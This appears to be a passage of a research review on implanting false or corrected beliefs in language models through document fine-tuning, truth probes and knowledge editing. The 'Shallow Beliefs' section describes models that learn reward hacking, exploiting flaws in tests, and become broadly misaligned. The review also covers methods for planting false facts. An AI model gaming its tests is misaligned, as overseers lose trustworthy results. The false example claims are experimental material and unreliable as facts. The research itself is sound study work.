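A model can recite a claim without relying on it, so Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of belief in three ways. They gave the model tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model, for example by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained truth probes on general knowledge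 and applied them to both the implanted claim and the one it was meant to replace.

For most claims, document training led the model to use the new claim in other tasks and defend it in debate, and the probes usually scored the new claim as true and the original as false. A persuasive system prompt also changed the probe readings, but the prompted model often abandoned the new claim when challenged. A probe reading alone is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

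In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated earlier. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up the style of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises the opposite worry, that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

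### Why some implanted claims stay brittle

Training instilled claims least firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text containing it. Such a claim conflicts with much else the model has learned, so a critical question can easily bring up evidence against it.

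Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims training would implant. The best predictor, the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training, explained about 60% of the variation on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted this less well.

These results suggest that training could replace a believed myth. In most cases, the model went from representing the original claim as true to representing it as false, and the method does not require the original claim to be correct. A true correction should also conflict less with the model's other knowledge. The claim that knuckle cracking is harmless fits what a model has learned about joints, while the false law of gravity fits almost nothing it has learned about planets.

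But a model that has read a myth thousands of times may give its correction a very low probability, which predicts that training on the correction will fail. The experiments can't separate the effect of low probability from the effect of conflict with other knowledge well, because the claims that conflicted most with other knowledge generally also had the lowest probability. Slocum and colleagues implanted some true facts, but they used them as controls for the stricter probes, not to replace myths.

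Labels and sources seem to matter less. As in *Negation Neglect*, warnings that a document was false had little effect on most claims and weakened belief only in those that contradicted basic knowledge. Attributing claims to well-known institutions made little difference compared with attributing them to invented ones or to no source, so citing eminent rheumatologists may not help much.

### When the old belief survives

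*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that a model can pass behavioural tests of belief while an older association still affects it. The paper studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly. Telling a model during training that such exploits are acceptable can prevent the broader misalignment, so Jose and Stastny tried to instil the same message by first training the model on about 56,000 documents.

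The model, again Llama 3.3 70B, expressed the new view and defended it under pressure. But after further training taught it to exploit tests, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A second set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, an association the model did not already have, and this link did affect what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training at this scale can form new associations but does not easily override old ones.

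A corrected myth might similarly keep influencing a model that has learned to state and defend the correction. The analogy is loose, though, because the experiment concerned an attitude rather than a fact. It also used only one model and one training environment.

Other evidence suggests that a partly replaced belief could have side effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how much of the original belief survived after they taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of recent events:

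surviving belief = (mean score of true version − mean score of false version) / σ

The scores come from a truth probe, and σ is their standard deviation on unrelated prompts. When the training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood, the belief that survived training correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Training on answers that described a world in which the falsehood was true caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

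If the same holds for true corrections, a developer should check both that the model states the correction and that it has come to represent it as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, so they didn't test whether training on varied documents would reduce the problem further.

### Speaking as Darwin without believing him

Training on a few hundred answers seems to change what a model represents as true much less than training on thousands of documents does. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this in models trained to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, converting each probe score s to a common scale:

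c = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Here s_false and s_true are the model's average scores for plain false and plain true statements, so c averages 0 for the false statements and 1 for the true ones. The shift is c after training minus c before. Training can rotate the truth direction, so a new probe was trained for each fine-tuned model.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Falsehoods defended | Falsehoods used in later reasoning |
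|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes broad misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training, the more intensive method, started from a written description of the figure's voice and worldview and first trained the model to prefer answers in that character. The last row comes from a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data. The probe shift in that row covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the other two numbers cover a wider range of falsehoods.

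Character training made the model defend falsehoods about as often as the misaligned model did, but it shifted the model's truth signal less than half as much. Behaviour alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much each kind of training had changed that signal.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief. The once-believed claims are plausible falsehoods, unlike most of the simple statements used to train the probes, so some of the shift could come only from the claims becoming more familiar. The probe scores are still somewhat related to behaviour. Models trained on 300 answers were about 7% likely to defend a claim with a low score and 27% likely to defend one with a high score. The size of the shift also depends on the layer. At a deeper layer, character training moved once-believed claims 0.20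 further toward "true" than it moved other falsehoods.

Training on a few hundred truthful answers would probably also leave most believed myths represented as true, even if the model started denying them. This is an inference from training a model to assert false claims that it already had good evidence against.

### One rule or many corrections

Truthfulness training and document training have nearly opposite strengths. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, truthfulness training on fewer than 200 questions changed a model's answers across TruthfulQA, without anyone having to list the other myths it repeated. But if this training teaches the model to report what it represents as true, it does not correct the myths the model believes.

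Documents can supply the missing correction, but a developer must first find the myth and write a corpus about it. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per claim generating documents, so 800 myths would cost roughly $64,000 before any training. Plausible corrections could cost less, since belief in the more plausible claims was already high with 10,000 documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined the two approaches. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each claim in a marked section of the prompt before its document. They wanted the model to learn to treat any claim in that section as true. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that treated the claim as true rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

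The model gave up these claims more readily under pressure than models trained on documents about each claim separately. But it remained better at distinguishing real things from invented ones, an ability that training on a single false claim damaged. For myths, this method would avoid a separate training run for each correction, but someone would still have to put the correction in the prompt, because the model learned to accept information and did not learn to find out which of its beliefs were wrong.

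### Whether a correction reaches its implications

Someone who learns that knuckle cracking is harmless should also stop advising arthritis patients to avoid it. Dai and colleagues found that models often fail to make this kind of connection with newly taught facts. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts about people and things, such as a person's new citizenship. The models recalled 97% to 100% of these facts. But when a question required combining a new fact with one they already knew, such as who leads the person's new country, they answered only 30% correctly without written reasoning. They answered 51% to 54% correctly when the same kind of question relied on their original facts.

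Shi traced the failure to how fine-tuning stores the fact. When Qwen2.5-7B processed a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of", its activations at a late layer were closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of cases before training and only 38% after. The model had learned to give the new country, such as "Japan", when asked directly, but in longer questions it often still processed the phrase as the old country.

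Shi's solution adds a term to the training loss:

L_read = |h − e|² / |e|²

Here h is the activation for the phrase, and e is the original model's activation when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Minimizing this term teaches the model to process the phrase as it would the name. This term and another that protects facts about other people together raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%.

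The method needs a correction that points to a familiar person, place or thing. It is less clear what e should be when the correction is that SOS stood for nothing.

More varied training text also helps. Slocum and colleagues compared their documents with an equal number of paraphrases of a single description. The paraphrases worked about as well on direct questions, but the documents were much better at getting the model to use the claim in other reasoning. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models use new facts better after training on background stories and multi-step questions. In Shi's tests, a similar method that had models write their own multi-step questions reached only 34% to 38%, so the benefit may depend on the model or on whether it can reason before answering.

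Correcting one fact can also make a model wrong about related facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, taught four models false answers to factual questions, such as Lyon as the capital of France, then tested facts linked to the altered one by up to five steps. The models got about 36% of the linked facts they had previously answered correctly wrong, though exact-match scoring may have counted some correct answers that were worded differently as errors. Errors were more likely on facts with popular answers, meaning answers shared by many other facts.

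Many myths concern familiar subjects, so correcting them could carry a similar risk. But a true correction should fit the surrounding facts better than "Lyon" does. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the damage by having the model rehearse a small set of popular facts during training.

How far a correction spreads may also depend on how general it is. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), edits to general facts affected the specific facts below them more than edits to specific facts affected general ones. Teaching a model what happens during a heart attack might therefore weaken the myth about coughing, while correcting the myth might teach it little about heart attacks.

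### Whether correcting one myth corrects others

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of whether correcting some myths leads a model to reject unrelated ones. They fine-tuned four open models on 1,611 false claims paired with corrections from fact-checkers, mixed with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers. The average share of new false claims that the models rejected rose from 46% to 76%.

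In a separate experiment, they trained a model only on health claims. The model then rejected 84% of new false claims about health, 69% about science and 62% about politics. They did not report rates for each subject before training, but in the main experiment the untrained models rejected between 42% and 51% of all false claims. If the subjects were about equally difficult, training on health claims raised the rejection of false claims about science and politics by very roughly 20 points.

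Corrections about health contain few facts about politics, so the model must have either used information it already had or learned to reject certain kinds of claim. Raza and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that misinformation has recognisable features, such as vague references to experts and emotional language, and that training teaches models to reject claims with those features. The reported tests included no true claims written in the same style, so part of the gain could come from rejecting such claims whether or not they are true. The tests also did not sort claims by what the models represented beforehand, so the models could have improved without rejecting any myth they had believed.

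Training on one subject can change truth readings on another. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study of misaligned models, fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the probes' truth readings for claims denying historical atrocities, but readings for neutral falsehoods barely changed. Because the change spread to harmful claims rather than to false claims in general, it gives little reason to expect that correcting a belief about knuckles would also correct one about SOS.
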